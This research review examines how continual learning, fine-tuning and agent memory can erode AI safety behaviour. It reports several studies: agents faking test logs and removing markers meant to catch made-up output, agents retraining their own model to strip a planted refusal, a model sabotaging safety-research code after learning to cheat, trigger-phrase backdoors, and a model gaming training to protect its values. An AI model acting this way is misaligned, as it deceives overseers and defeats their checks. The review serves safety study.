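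The hypothesis begins with an analogy to heat. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of fast and slow molecules, and random motion destroys it. An aligned model is also an unusual arrangement, so random changes should destroy its alignment too. But Clymer and colleagues point out that a misaligned model that hides its misalignment well enough to pass every test is also an unusual arrangement. Without some further reason, random changes would not tend to turn one into the other.

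A model's values might drift because far more goals are compatible with pretending to be aligned than with being aligned. For this to produce drift, three things would have to be true. First, weight settings that produce a dangerous model that hides the danger well would have to be much more common than settings that produce an aligned one. Second, training would have to be able to move between the two kinds without passing through settings that score badly. Third, long training would have to end up in the more common kind, wherever it began. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

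They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents. Each agent had its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and a trait that determined whether developers could detect this. The simulation replaced misaligned agents that were detectable with new aligned ones, whose traits it drew from the current population. Agents that drifted quickly soon disappeared, so the average time before an agent drifted grew in proportion to the number of steps. If that time is about *t* after *t* steps, the rate of drift is proportional to 1/*t*, and the total drift grows like

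∫ d*t*/*t* = ln *t*.

The amount of drift between steps 10 and 100 would then equal the amount between steps 100 and 1,000. However, when few of the initial agents were stable, much more hidden misalignment built up before drift slowed. The simulation also assumes that developers can replace agents and that stability passes to the replacements, which may not hold for a single model that everybody uses.

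A second, less reassuring simulation trained a model made of four numbers, including one for its alignment and two for the faults of a detector that measured alignment. Each time the detector found a problem, training improved the alignment slightly but made the detector less likely to find the next one. Small random pushes towards misalignment could then accumulate undetected. Alignment fell to zero unless the simulation penalized weakening the detector. Such a penalty might exist in real models if a detector relies on the same internal features that the model needs for its work.

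Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, wasn't trained to be harmless or honest, but its written reasoning appears mostly benign. In their own small experiment, fine-tuning barely changed how LLaMA-70B responded to dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting itself. With GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which doesn't fit steady drift either.

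The best reply to the heat analogy seems to be one from a reader of the post, who argued that if further changes damage a model's fine-tuning, it would probably go back to behaving like the base model, the version produced by pretraining, before any post-training. It might behave badly and inconsistently, but it would have no new goal. The reader added that "drift" is the wrong word for a model that becomes misaligned because developers train it to complete tasks, since it has learned what they rewarded.

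This is persuasive about random damage, but it doesn't address the worry about learning on the job, where the rewards push consistently in one direction. The reader more or less concedes that worry, in different words, in their second point. A model that only reverts to its base behaviour could also do harm, for example by answering dangerous requests it used to refuse.

### Would an agent protect the values it has?

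A commenter on *Value systematization* asked why any agent would rewrite its values. If it cares about three things and finds a principle that summarises them, it still cares about the three things. It might use the principle as a shortcut, but it would keep checking the results against what it originally wanted.

Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague for this. Someone with two moral rules, one of them against lying, has no settled answer when the rules conflict or when it is unclear what counts as a lie. A capable mind will notice that such rules don't quite make sense and try to repair them, and the repair can change the rules. Another commenter suggested that the agent could instead add exceptions case by case, as expert chess players refine their rules of thumb. It would then have more complicated values and no overarching principle.

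It is unclear which of these a language model would do, but that could depend on how its memory works. The first commenter thought people drift because they forget which values were original and which were shortcuts. An agent that saves its conclusions without the reasons would have the same problem, and Patel found that Claude Code's summaries could lose reasons. Frozen weights would help, because an agent that learns only through notes starts each session with the values from its training and has to weigh the saved principle against them.

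An agent that can protect its values from change can also protect bad ones, a problem raised in the discussion beneath *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. An agent working on a long project might realise that the next update will reward a trick over real progress. To keep its present aims, it could perform the trick during training and then return to the real work. The same behaviour would defeat a developer's attempt to correct bad values. One participant thought this behaviour more likely in deployment than in ordinary training, since the agent's work continues after the update and gives it something to protect.

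Another participant doubted that dangerous goals would emerge from shared text memories at all. Selection among notes is weaker than reinforcement learning and probably more benign, so if training did not produce power-seeking goals, selection among notes is unlikely to produce them. Notes that help immediately should also spread faster than notes that serve a long-term plan, so the participant expected sloppy work and reward hacking to spread first. This seems right for present systems, whose weights are fixed and whose memories are text. The participant accepted that other kinds of memory could be worse.

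Clymer and colleagues mention friends who have kept roughly the same values for a decade, and see no reason why AIs should be less stable. The LessWrong post argues the opposite, citing people whose jobs changed their character. Both things happen to people, so neither example is much evidence of how often either would happen to a model.

Much therefore depends on whether character training can withstand later learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that character training will improve until even heavy fine-tuning can't easily override it, and that a model with deeply instilled values would not reason its way out of them. This is more plausible for agents that learn through notes, which leave the weights unchanged, than for agents that learn through weight updates, which can erase what character training instilled. Experiments have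 already found that further training weakens safety behaviour. In the survey, eight of nine respondents expected continually learning language-model agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant drift in early transformative systems.

### Ways continual learning could help

A deployed model that can be changed could also be easier to correct. A developer could retrain the model as soon as someone noticed a fault, which might work better than a written instruction like the one OpenAI gave Codex about goblins. However, a method that teaches new skills well might not teach values well.

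Developers can already examine a model's written reasoning and its actions, and readable memories would add a record of what it has learned. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it tells people, and would be harder to fake. That is plausible while nobody checks the memories, but an agent that knew about the checks could fake its notes too.

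Memory could also improve a model's explanations of its own conduct. Some developers train models to confess to bad behaviour, but software often removes a model's earlier reasoning from the context once the model has answered. The model may then lack the information it needs to explain what it did. A model with a detailed memory of past sessions could give a fuller account, if it were honest.

### Which premises can be tested

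*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the same LessWrong series, proposes several experiments. Researchers could run most of them, and the others in the table, on existing models.

| Premise | Possible test | What a positive result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A job's rewards change conduct elsewhere | Train a model on work that rewards bad conduct, then test it on unrelated tasks | Whether real jobs reward bad conduct strongly enough |
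| Agents reorganise conflicting goals | Train in two goals that apply in different settings, then put the model where both apply | Whether goals planted by researchers behave like ordinary ones |
| New beliefs change how values apply | Teach a model that a new animal lives on the Pitcairn Islands, then see how it values the animal's life | Whether larger discoveries have larger effects |
| Reflection reaches a stable result | Ask a model to revise a list of principles, pass the revision to a new copy, and repeat until the changes stop | Whether the model acts on the principles it writes |
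| Goals spread through shared memory | Put a note that promotes a goal into a shared text store, then count the copies that repeat it | Whether such notes arise without help, and whether unreadable memories behave alike |

The same post suggests studying larger discoveries with "vintage" models, trained only on text from before a certain date. Researchers could explain a later philosophical breakthrough to such a model and see whether it works out what the breakthrough implies for its values. Herd thinks researchers could also observe changes in belief in simple text-based worlds, where the agents' incompetence would not matter.

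The claims about how common dangerous weight settings are will be much harder to test, because nobody can survey the possible settings of a large model or reliably recognise a well-hidden goal. Experiments on unreadable shared memories can't be run until developers decide how to build such memories. Researchers could already run an easier experiment, in which they tell a model not to reflect on its values, give it a long series of conflicts between those values, and see whether its decisions change anyway.

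## Experiments on how further training affects safety behaviour

In most experiments on how further training affects safety behaviour, researchers fine-tune a model once on data they prepared and test it before and after. In a few, they apply several updates in a row, but they do not follow a model that learns from its users. These experiments show clearly that further training can damage safety behaviour, but they are only indirect evidence of how fast a model would lose it while learning during deployment.

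### Harmless data and lost refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. More surprisingly, harmful answers also increased after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of harmless, everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to over 30% of dangerous requests, up from about 5%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat did so for about 16%, up from almost none.

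Further training on harmless data also makes newer models easier to attack. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, another harmless set of instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both are small open models, so the result is weak evidence of how the same training would affect the largest current models.

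Qi and colleagues later offered an explanation. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. For example, a model might start nearly all its replies to dangerous requests with "I can't", and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. In an ordinary instruction dataset, nearly every reply goes straight to the answer. Training on it makes the model more likely to start that way after any request, including a dangerous one, and once the model has started to answer, little stops it from continuing.

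### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a different kind of damage, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. When they then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes replied that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions chosen to show the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

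In two control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned the character of an assistant that would secretly plant a security hole, as well as the skill of writing one. The model misbehaved much less when it was trained on only 500 of the examples for the same number of steps, so the variety of examples also mattered.

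The retrained model still refused many harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. In another version of the experiment, the code in the training data was insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved on other questions only when they contained the phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would probably have found nothing wrong.

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained open models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment, at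 least by their tests.

The experiment closest to learning on the job is in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training then improved its behaviour in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

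This supports the premise that rewards on one job can change how a model behaves elsewhere. But the effect depended on how the model interpreted its cheating. When it was trained with instructions that allowed cheating, it still cheated, but the misbehaviour mostly did not spread. Cursor's Composer also learned to game its rewards during real programming work, but in much milder ways.

### Losses over several updates

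In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples of each, and measured its safety after every subject. Their safety score averages three tests of how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are and how free they are of social bias.

| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science | Average loss per subject |
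|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 | 13.3 |
| With 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 | 8.1 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 7.4 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 2.0 |

Guo and colleagues compared their method, SafeAnchor, with SafeGrad, an earlier defence that removes the part of each weight change that conflicts with safety training. After training on five subjects, the model had kept 27% of its original score with ordinary fine-tuning, 56% with safety examples, 59% with SafeGrad and 89% with SafeAnchor. The order of the first three subjects made little difference, and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model gave similar results over those three.

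The size of these losses is less certain than their direction. Refusals make up a third of the score, so losing all of them would lower it by at most 33 points. The unprotected model lost 66, so its truthfulness, its fairness or both must have fallen sharply too, which would be a surprising result of training on medicine and law. The starting score is also odd, because an average of 91.4 requires at least 74% on the truthfulness test. The newer models that Bach and colleagues fine-tuned scored between 38% and 50% on a test of the same name, and the training method changed a model's score by about 12 points at most. The two teams may have marked the test differently, but the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

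Bach and colleagues trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension, in that order. They report the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four stages, so their main results do not show how much each stage weakened safety.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
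| Randomly chosen examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for answering differently from the original model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with medium-sized gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The last row shows their own method. O-LoRA gives each new task an adapter that changes the model in directions that earlier adapters did not use. It came second on all three models here, but in Guo and colleagues' experiment it kept only about five points more than ordinary fine-tuning after three subjects. It is too early to rank the defences, because the two studies used different models, tasks and measures, and in each the researchers' own method came first.

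### Blocking changes that affect refusals

SafeAnchor first works out which changes to the weights would affect safety. It takes 500 examples of good conduct, both refusals and helpful answers, and calculates how sensitive the model's probabilities for those answers are to each possible change. EWC does this for one weight at a time, whereas SafeAnchor measures the effect of combinations, such as raising one weight while lowering another. This is practical because SafeAnchor trains only small adapters. On average, about eight combinations per layer accounted for 90% of the sensitivity.

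If the columns of *V* are these protected directions and *g* is the gradient for the new task, the program trains on

*g̃* = *g* − *VV*ᵀ*g*,

which is the gradient without the part that lies in a protected direction. In the two-weight example, let task A stand for refusals. A's answer depends only on *w*₁ + *w*₂, so the protected direction is (1, 1). At the starting weights (1, 1), task B's gradient is (−2, 0). Its protected part is (−1, −1), and removing that leaves (−1, 1). A step with a learning rate of 0.5 then moves the weights to (1.5, 0.5), whose sum is still 2. Further steps lead towards (3, −1), which solves both tasks and which EWC could not reach.

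In a real model, blocking these directions completely also blocks some useful learning, so Guo and colleagues relax the rule in layers that matter less for safety. After training on three subjects, the model scored 79.6 on safety and 58.3 on the subjects under the strict rule, and 82.4 and 60.8 under the relaxed rule.

Two additions raised the safety score to 85.2. One penalises the model for answering the safety examples differently from its previous version. The other tests the model after each subject on 200 harmful requests held out from training. If refusals have fallen more than 5% below the original rate, it briefly retrains the model with safety examples. This test matters more over a long sequence, because the penalty compares each version only with the one before it. Guo and colleagues also warn that a long enough sequence could use up the unprotected directions, though they saw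 no sign of this after five subjects.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that protecting weights is not enough. Leaving out a factor for the layer's activation function, the output of a layer with weights *W* and input *h* changes by about

*W*Δ*h* + Δ*W* *h*.

Even if a layer's Δ*W* is zero, its output changes when its input does. Their method therefore also penalises changes in the internal features that are active when the model refuses. They report that, in one-off fine-tuning of four models, this method led to fewer harmful answers than rival defences did. The argument has a gap, because for a given prompt a layer's input changes only if earlier weights have changed, so perfect protection of every layer would make the second penalty unnecessary. Real protection is partial, so the penalty may still help.

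Sometimes a developer wants to teach a model new values without losing the old ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, train a model on successive sets of preferences, each made up of pairs of better and worse answers. Their program keeps some old pairs and mixes them into each new round. If *p* is a score between 0 and 1 for how firmly the model favours the better answer, the loss for a pair is

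−(1 − *p*)² log *p*.

The first factor is 0.01 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.64 when *p* is 0.2, so training concentrates on pairs that the model has not learned or has forgotten. The program then shrinks the part of the new weight change that overlaps with earlier changes. Li and colleagues report that, on a sequence of six tasks, models retained old preferences better than with earlier methods. But the program cannot detect when a stored preference is out of date, so a developer who changes a rule has to find and remove the old pairs.

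### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

Bach and colleagues leave the training procedure alone and choose what goes into it. For each example, the program computes the length of the gradient,

*G*ᵢ = ‖∇_θ *L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ; θ)‖,

which shows how hard that example alone would push the weights. It discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, then keeps the fifth of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median length. This needs no safety examples, although it adds about 51% to the computing cost.

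To test the idea, researchers trained models on three different fifths of the Dolly dataset. Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 18.4% of the time after training on the fifth with the largest gradients, 12.7% after a random fifth and 5.8% after the fifth with medium gradients. In the four-task experiment, training on examples with small gradients was safer still, but the models learned slightly less. Limiting the size of each weight change is much simpler but helped little. In the four-task experiment, it lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%, so what an example teaches seems to matter as well as how much it changes the weights.

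The examples with large gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, where the model would normally have written a paragraph. A firm could probably do without many of those, but it would need corrections, which may well have large gradients too. If a model is confident that a March invoice belongs to the first quarter, training it on an example with the answer "third" produces a large gradient. The filter might therefore remove a correction that the bookkeeper wanted the model to learn.

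### Do models spring back to their pretrained behaviour?

Jiaming Ji and colleagues proposed a general reason for the loss of safety, which they call elasticity. They compare a model to a stretched spring. Pretraining sets its natural shape, safety training pulls it away, and any further training lets it return part of the way. In their account, the force with which a dataset *D* holds the model in place is

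*F* ∝ |*D*| · Δ*D*_KL,

where |*D*| is the size of the dataset and Δ*D*_KL is how far the model's outputs have moved from those the dataset taught. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data and the two forces balance, a disturbance moves the model 10,000 times as far from its safety training as from its pretraining. On this account it hardly matters what the new data contain, which would explain why harmless data can weaken refusals. Ji and colleagues also found that the effect grows with the size of the model.

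Bach and colleagues looked for this return by measuring how far their retrained models were from the pretrained and safety-trained versions. Models trained on large-gradient examples were closer to the pretrained version than models trained on medium-gradient ones (a distance of 0.14 against 0.18 for Qwen, and 0.51 against 0.68 for Llama). They were also further from the safety-trained version.

That fits elasticity, but there could also be a simpler explanation. Short, plain answers resemble ordinary web text more than a chatbot's paragraphs do, so a model that learns to write them will look more like its pretrained version even if nothing pulls it back. The distances also don't match the damage across models. Llama stayed much closer to its safety-trained version than Qwen did, yet large-gradient training made both about equally easy to attack. Bach and colleagues checked whether the gradients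 point back towards the pretrained weights. They found only a modest tendency in the last layer and call this evidence preliminary.

Elasticity does not explain emergent misalignment well. If any further training moved a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, secure code should have done as much harm as insecure code, and a stated reason for wanting insecure code should have made no difference. The theory is a reasonable account of how a model loses refusals, and it resembles the suggestion that a damaged model would fall back on its base behaviour. A model that learns to cheat and then sabotages safety research looks more like one that has acquired a new disposition.

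### Losing refusals while the weights stay frozen

*Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 paper, found that using memory can also make an agent less safe. According to MEXC News' *Self-Evolving AI Agents Can ‘Unlearn’ Safety, Study Warns*, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% once it began using its memory of earlier work. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This rise is smaller than the fall in refusals because an agent can agree to a harmful task and then fail at it.

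A likely cause is that the agent's memory consisted mostly of jobs it had completed. Each of these records shows the agent complying with a request, and a context full of such examples could encourage the model to comply again, much as harmless fine-tuning does. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not orders, raised its refusal rate, but not to the original level.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model surrounded by prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can learn bad behaviour through changes to any of these, not only memory. The agents in the 2025 study also issued refunds automatically and leaked private data through tools they had built themselves. Safety checks on new tools reduced the vulnerabilities.

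Agents that rewrite their own software can also learn to cheat in this way. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that modifies an agent's code, tests each new version on tasks and keeps an archive of the results. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), a second-hand account on the blog tianpan.co, reports that the system faked logs of tests it had not run and removed markers that its developers had added to detect made-up output.

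The distinction between changing the software and changing the weights may not last. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that agents asked to repair an application retrained the model they were running on, and in one test removed a refusal that the testers had planted.

An operator can delete a bad note, but if the problem comes from a thousand harmless records of the agent agreeing to requests, there may be no single note to blame. Deleting all of them would also delete what the agent learned about its job.

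### From one-off fine-tuning to learning in use

The updates in these experiments were large. For each subject, Guo and colleagues trained on 5,000 unfamiliar examples three times in batches of 16, which changed the weights nearly 940 times. A day of ordinary work might change a model much less. Bach and colleagues cite research on "safety basins", regions of weight settings within which refusals hold and beyond which they collapse abruptly. Small updates could stay inside such a region for a long time, but they would eventually leave it if they all moved the weights in the same direction. Because the collapse is abrupt, there might be little warning beforehand.

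None of these experiments tests more than five updates in a row, whereas a new checkpoint every five hours makes about 144 a month. If each update did a tenth as much damage as training on one of SafeAnchor's subjects, a month of updates would lower the safety score by 28 points, even with SafeAnchor's protection. If each did a thousandth as much, the drop would be 0.3 points. The experiments don't establish how damage shrinks as updates get smaller, so it is unclear which estimate is closer to the truth.

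The source of the data probably matters at least as much. In the experiments on sequences of updates, models learned from answers written by others. Composer learns by reinforcement from its own outputs, which Shenfeld and colleagues found causes less forgetting. The fine-tuning results may therefore exaggerate how quickly such a system would lose its refusals. But learning from its own outputs does not reliably protect a model that is rewarded for bad conduct, because Anthropic's model also learned this way and its misbehaviour still spread. Real users can also be hostile, and an agent that learns separately for each customer could receive ten harmful examples in a morning.

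A developer that updates in batches can add safety examples every time. In SafeAnchor's experiment, making these examples 10% of the data reduced the average loss from 13.3 to 8.1 points per subject, a useful but insufficient improvement. A large laboratory could do far more by repeating much of its post-training before each release, and the quick repair of OpenAI's misaligned models suggests that this might work well for some kinds of damage. An agent that updated its own weights at a customer's office would need access to the safety examples and tests there. Even then, the examples would mainly protect the behaviour they cover. For instance, training a law firm's agent on five hundred refusals to help build weapons might keep it from explaining how to build one but not from falsifying timesheets.

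## What a safety test still shows once the model changes

To find out whether an update has weakened a model's refusals, a developer has to test the model again. Tests before release depend on users getting the same checkpoint that testers examined. Government AI safety institutes depend on this too, as Barez points out in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An institute's report on a model's abilities and risks describes the released model only because nobody changes the weights between the test and the release.

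A safety test is an imperfect guide to how a model will behave in use even when the weights stay frozen, because users ask questions that testers did not think of and companies change the software around the model. Changing the weights adds a more basic problem, because the results then describe a different model from the one people use.

### CodeBot after six months

Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that learns from its users' reactions. In tests before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. Barez describes three ways these results could go out of date over the next six months.

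Security researchers discuss attacks with CodeBot for good reasons, and it learns more about how to carry them out. Users also argue with its refusals, often by truthfully saying that they test security for a living. Suppose 97 of every 100 users who argue are honest. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it learns to give way to those who argue, including the three who are dishonest. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer them more cautiously than it answers other users.

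Repeating the original tests would reveal new hacking knowledge or weaker refusals, but it wouldn't reveal whether CodeBot behaves well only for testers. Barez warns that constant testing could make this problem worse, because the model would learn from the tests too. A developer could largely avoid that by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting the copy.

The scenarios are not equally well supported. Experiments have shown that further training can weaken refusals, even when the data are harmless. The idea that a model would learn from ordinary users how to spot a tester is more speculative. Barez himself thought in January 2026 that the leading models were still fairly far from continual learning on this scale.

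### How far 3,000 clean tests reach

Suppose testers send CodeBot 3,000 independent dangerous requests, typical of those that users send, and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The model could still give up to about 1,000 harmful answers per million dangerous requests. This bound applies only to that checkpoint and the kinds of requests they tested.

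A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, produces about 1,750 a year. It would have to run a total of about 5.3 million tests a year to establish the same bound for each checkpoint. If it trained separate weights for each of 1,000 firms at the same rate, it would need 5.3 billion.

A smaller test can still catch a large increase in the failure rate. If an update raised the rate to 5%, a test with 60 requests would have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. Testing every checkpoint this way would take only 105,000 runs a year. But if the rate rose to 0.5%, the same test would miss it about three times in four.

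The developer could also pool results, for example by running ten tests on each of 300 successive checkpoints over about two months. If the models passed all 3,000 tests, the developer could be 95% confident that the average failure rate over the period was below 0.1%. But a single checkpoint that failed 20% of the time would still have an 11% chance of passing its ten tests, and would raise the average by only 0.07 percentage points.

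Repeated updates also give serious faults more chances to appear. Suppose each update has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices. The chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 83%.

To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the chance per update would have to be about one in 34,000.

The 83% depends heavily on an assumed rate that nobody has measured. At 0.001% per update, the yearly risk would be under 2%. Real updates are also not independent, because they share a reward formula and a method of collecting data. One mistake in the formula could affect hundreds of updates in a row, while a sound formula could produce a year with no faults. Still, the calculation shows that a risk small enough to accept for one release may be too large for a product with 1,750 releases a year.

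### Two models that give the same answers

Testing every checkpoint is expensive, so a developer would like a test that also covers the next few updates. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that a model's answers alone cannot guarantee that it will stay safe after an update, however many questions testers ask.

They start with a set *O* of forbidden pairs (*x*, *y*). For example, *x* could be a request for help with building a bomb and *y* any answer that gives usable instructions. A model *f* with weights θ is statically aligned if

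*f*_θ(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair in *O*.

Training the model for one step on a set of examples *V* gives it new weights

θ₊ = θ − α · ∇*L*(θ; *V*),

where *L* is the loss and α the step size. The model is robustly aligned with respect to *V* if, for every α of zero or more, the updated model also avoids every pair in *O*.

According to their theorem, static alignment does not imply robust alignment for any choice of *O* and *V*, apart from some degenerate cases. Also by the theorem, no black-box evaluation, which uses only inputs and outputs, can certify robust alignment.

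A two-weight network that computes *w*₂*w*₁*x* shows why. One copy has *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1, and the other has *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1. Both return *x* for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

Both copies now take one training step on the input 1, with a correct output of 2, half the squared error as the loss, and a learning rate of 0.1. They have the same error, but the slope for each weight is the error multiplied by the other weight. In the balanced copy, both weights rise to 1.1 and the output becomes 1.21. In the lopsided copy, *w*₁ rises only from 10 to 10.01, but *w*₂ rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and the output becomes about 11. The two copies gave identical answers before the update but behave very differently after the same training.

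The proof does this with whole layers. It replaces the product *W*₂*W*₁ with (*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁), where *A* is an invertible matrix. The two products are equal, so the model's answers stay the same, but *A* affects what the next training step does. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose *A* so that one step on harmless data produces a forbidden answer. In a second theorem, they prove that the number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the model's number of hidden parameters.

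### Building a fragile model

For their experiments, Bakman and colleagues used a different method, and trained language models to become unsafe after one update. The training minimised

*L*(θ; safe answers) + *L*(θ − η∇*L*(θ; harmless examples); harmful answers).

The left-hand term rewards the model for answering safely with its current weights. The right-hand term rewards it for answering harmfully after one training step of size η on 32 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers then measured how often an automatic judge rated the models' answers to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, as safe before and after one training step on various harmless data.

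| Model | Before the update | After the same Alpaca examples | After other Alpaca examples | After Dolly instructions | After school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

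Before the update, a tester who used AdvBench to choose between the two Mistral models would have picked the fragile one. The same method also hid other kinds of misbehaviour. After one step, a fragile Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2%, because it had learned to answer dishonestly. Another revealed information about fictional authors that it had withheld before the update.

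To measure how much a model could hide, the researchers trained Llama adapters to conceal random sequences of tokens. They counted a sequence as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 10% before the update and at least 90% afterwards. The number of hidden sequences rose roughly in line with adapter size. This fits the second theorem, though they tested only four adapter sizes on one model.

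These results show that fragile models can exist, but not how common they are. Bakman and colleagues built theirs on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. The original Llama hardly changed after one step. Even the fragile models stayed mostly safe after a step on mathematics problems, and the method stopped working when the step was ten times smaller. The formal definition is also stricter than a developer needs, because it requires a model to stay safe after a step of any size. The ordinary Mistral model also broke down at the largest step size tested.

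The danger is greatest when someone has a reason to build such a model. A company might download an open model from an unfamiliar source, test it thoroughly, and then fine-tune it on its own harmless documents. Gloaguen and colleagues studied a similar method as an attack.

Despite the theorem, a company could still fine-tune a copy of the model, test the copy, and find the problem before any user did. The theorem is therefore a good reason to test every updated model rather than to dismiss testing in general.

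### Testing the path as well as the starting point

Testing after every update is impractical if a general-purpose system learns separately for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators study trajectories, the paths along which a system's behaviour changes as it learns. They want to know which kinds of behaviour a system could develop and how likely each is, and to predict how a particular deployed copy will change.

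They suggest doing this in a sandbox, a simulated deployment in which copies of the system learn over many sessions. The evaluators could script the inputs, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off and test each copy's abilities and tendencies.

To study CodeBot, evaluators might put 200 copies through six simulated months. Some would work with security researchers, some with users who argue about refusals, and some with an attacker who tries to change the model gradually. A weekly test would show how many copies had stopped refusing requests they used to refuse, and after what kind of experience.

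A monitor could then be trained on these records to forecast a system's later behaviour from its present state and next interactions, and to estimate how uncertain the forecast is. For in-context learning, Bigelow and colleagues have built something similar that predicts how a model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its input. Predicting the effect of weight updates from months of conversation would be much harder.

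### Two reasons a forecast might fail

Small differences may grow. In a chaotic system, a small gap δ₀ between two starting states grows roughly as

δₜ ≈ δ₀ · e^(λ*t*),

with λ, the Lyapunov exponent, greater than zero. This is why weather forecasts fail beyond a certain point even though meteorologists know the equations well. Suppose the gap between two copies of CodeBot doubles every ten updates. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would then extend a reliable forecast by only about 33 updates, or a week at one update every five hours.

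A system may also have several attractors, stable patterns of behavior that it settles into after different histories. Suppose one user history in 1,000 leads CodeBot to agree with everything. Evaluators who ran 200 random histories would have an 82% chance of missing this, but among a million users it would happen to about 1,000. Users who enjoy the agreement may reward it, which makes the pattern harder to leave. An attacker could also search for inputs that lead to it.

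Evaluators can demonstrate either problem with a single example, but no number of clean runs rules it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both plausible for language models, mostly by analogy with other systems, and say that experiments are needed to show how common they are.

Chaos would probably make it harder to predict what an individual copy will do than to find out which behaviours are possible. A meteorologist cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next July but can say how wet July usually is. Similarly, evaluators might learn that 2% of copies stop refusing harmful requests without knowing which ones. Several attractors would be a greater obstacle, because the test runs could miss a whole type of behaviour.

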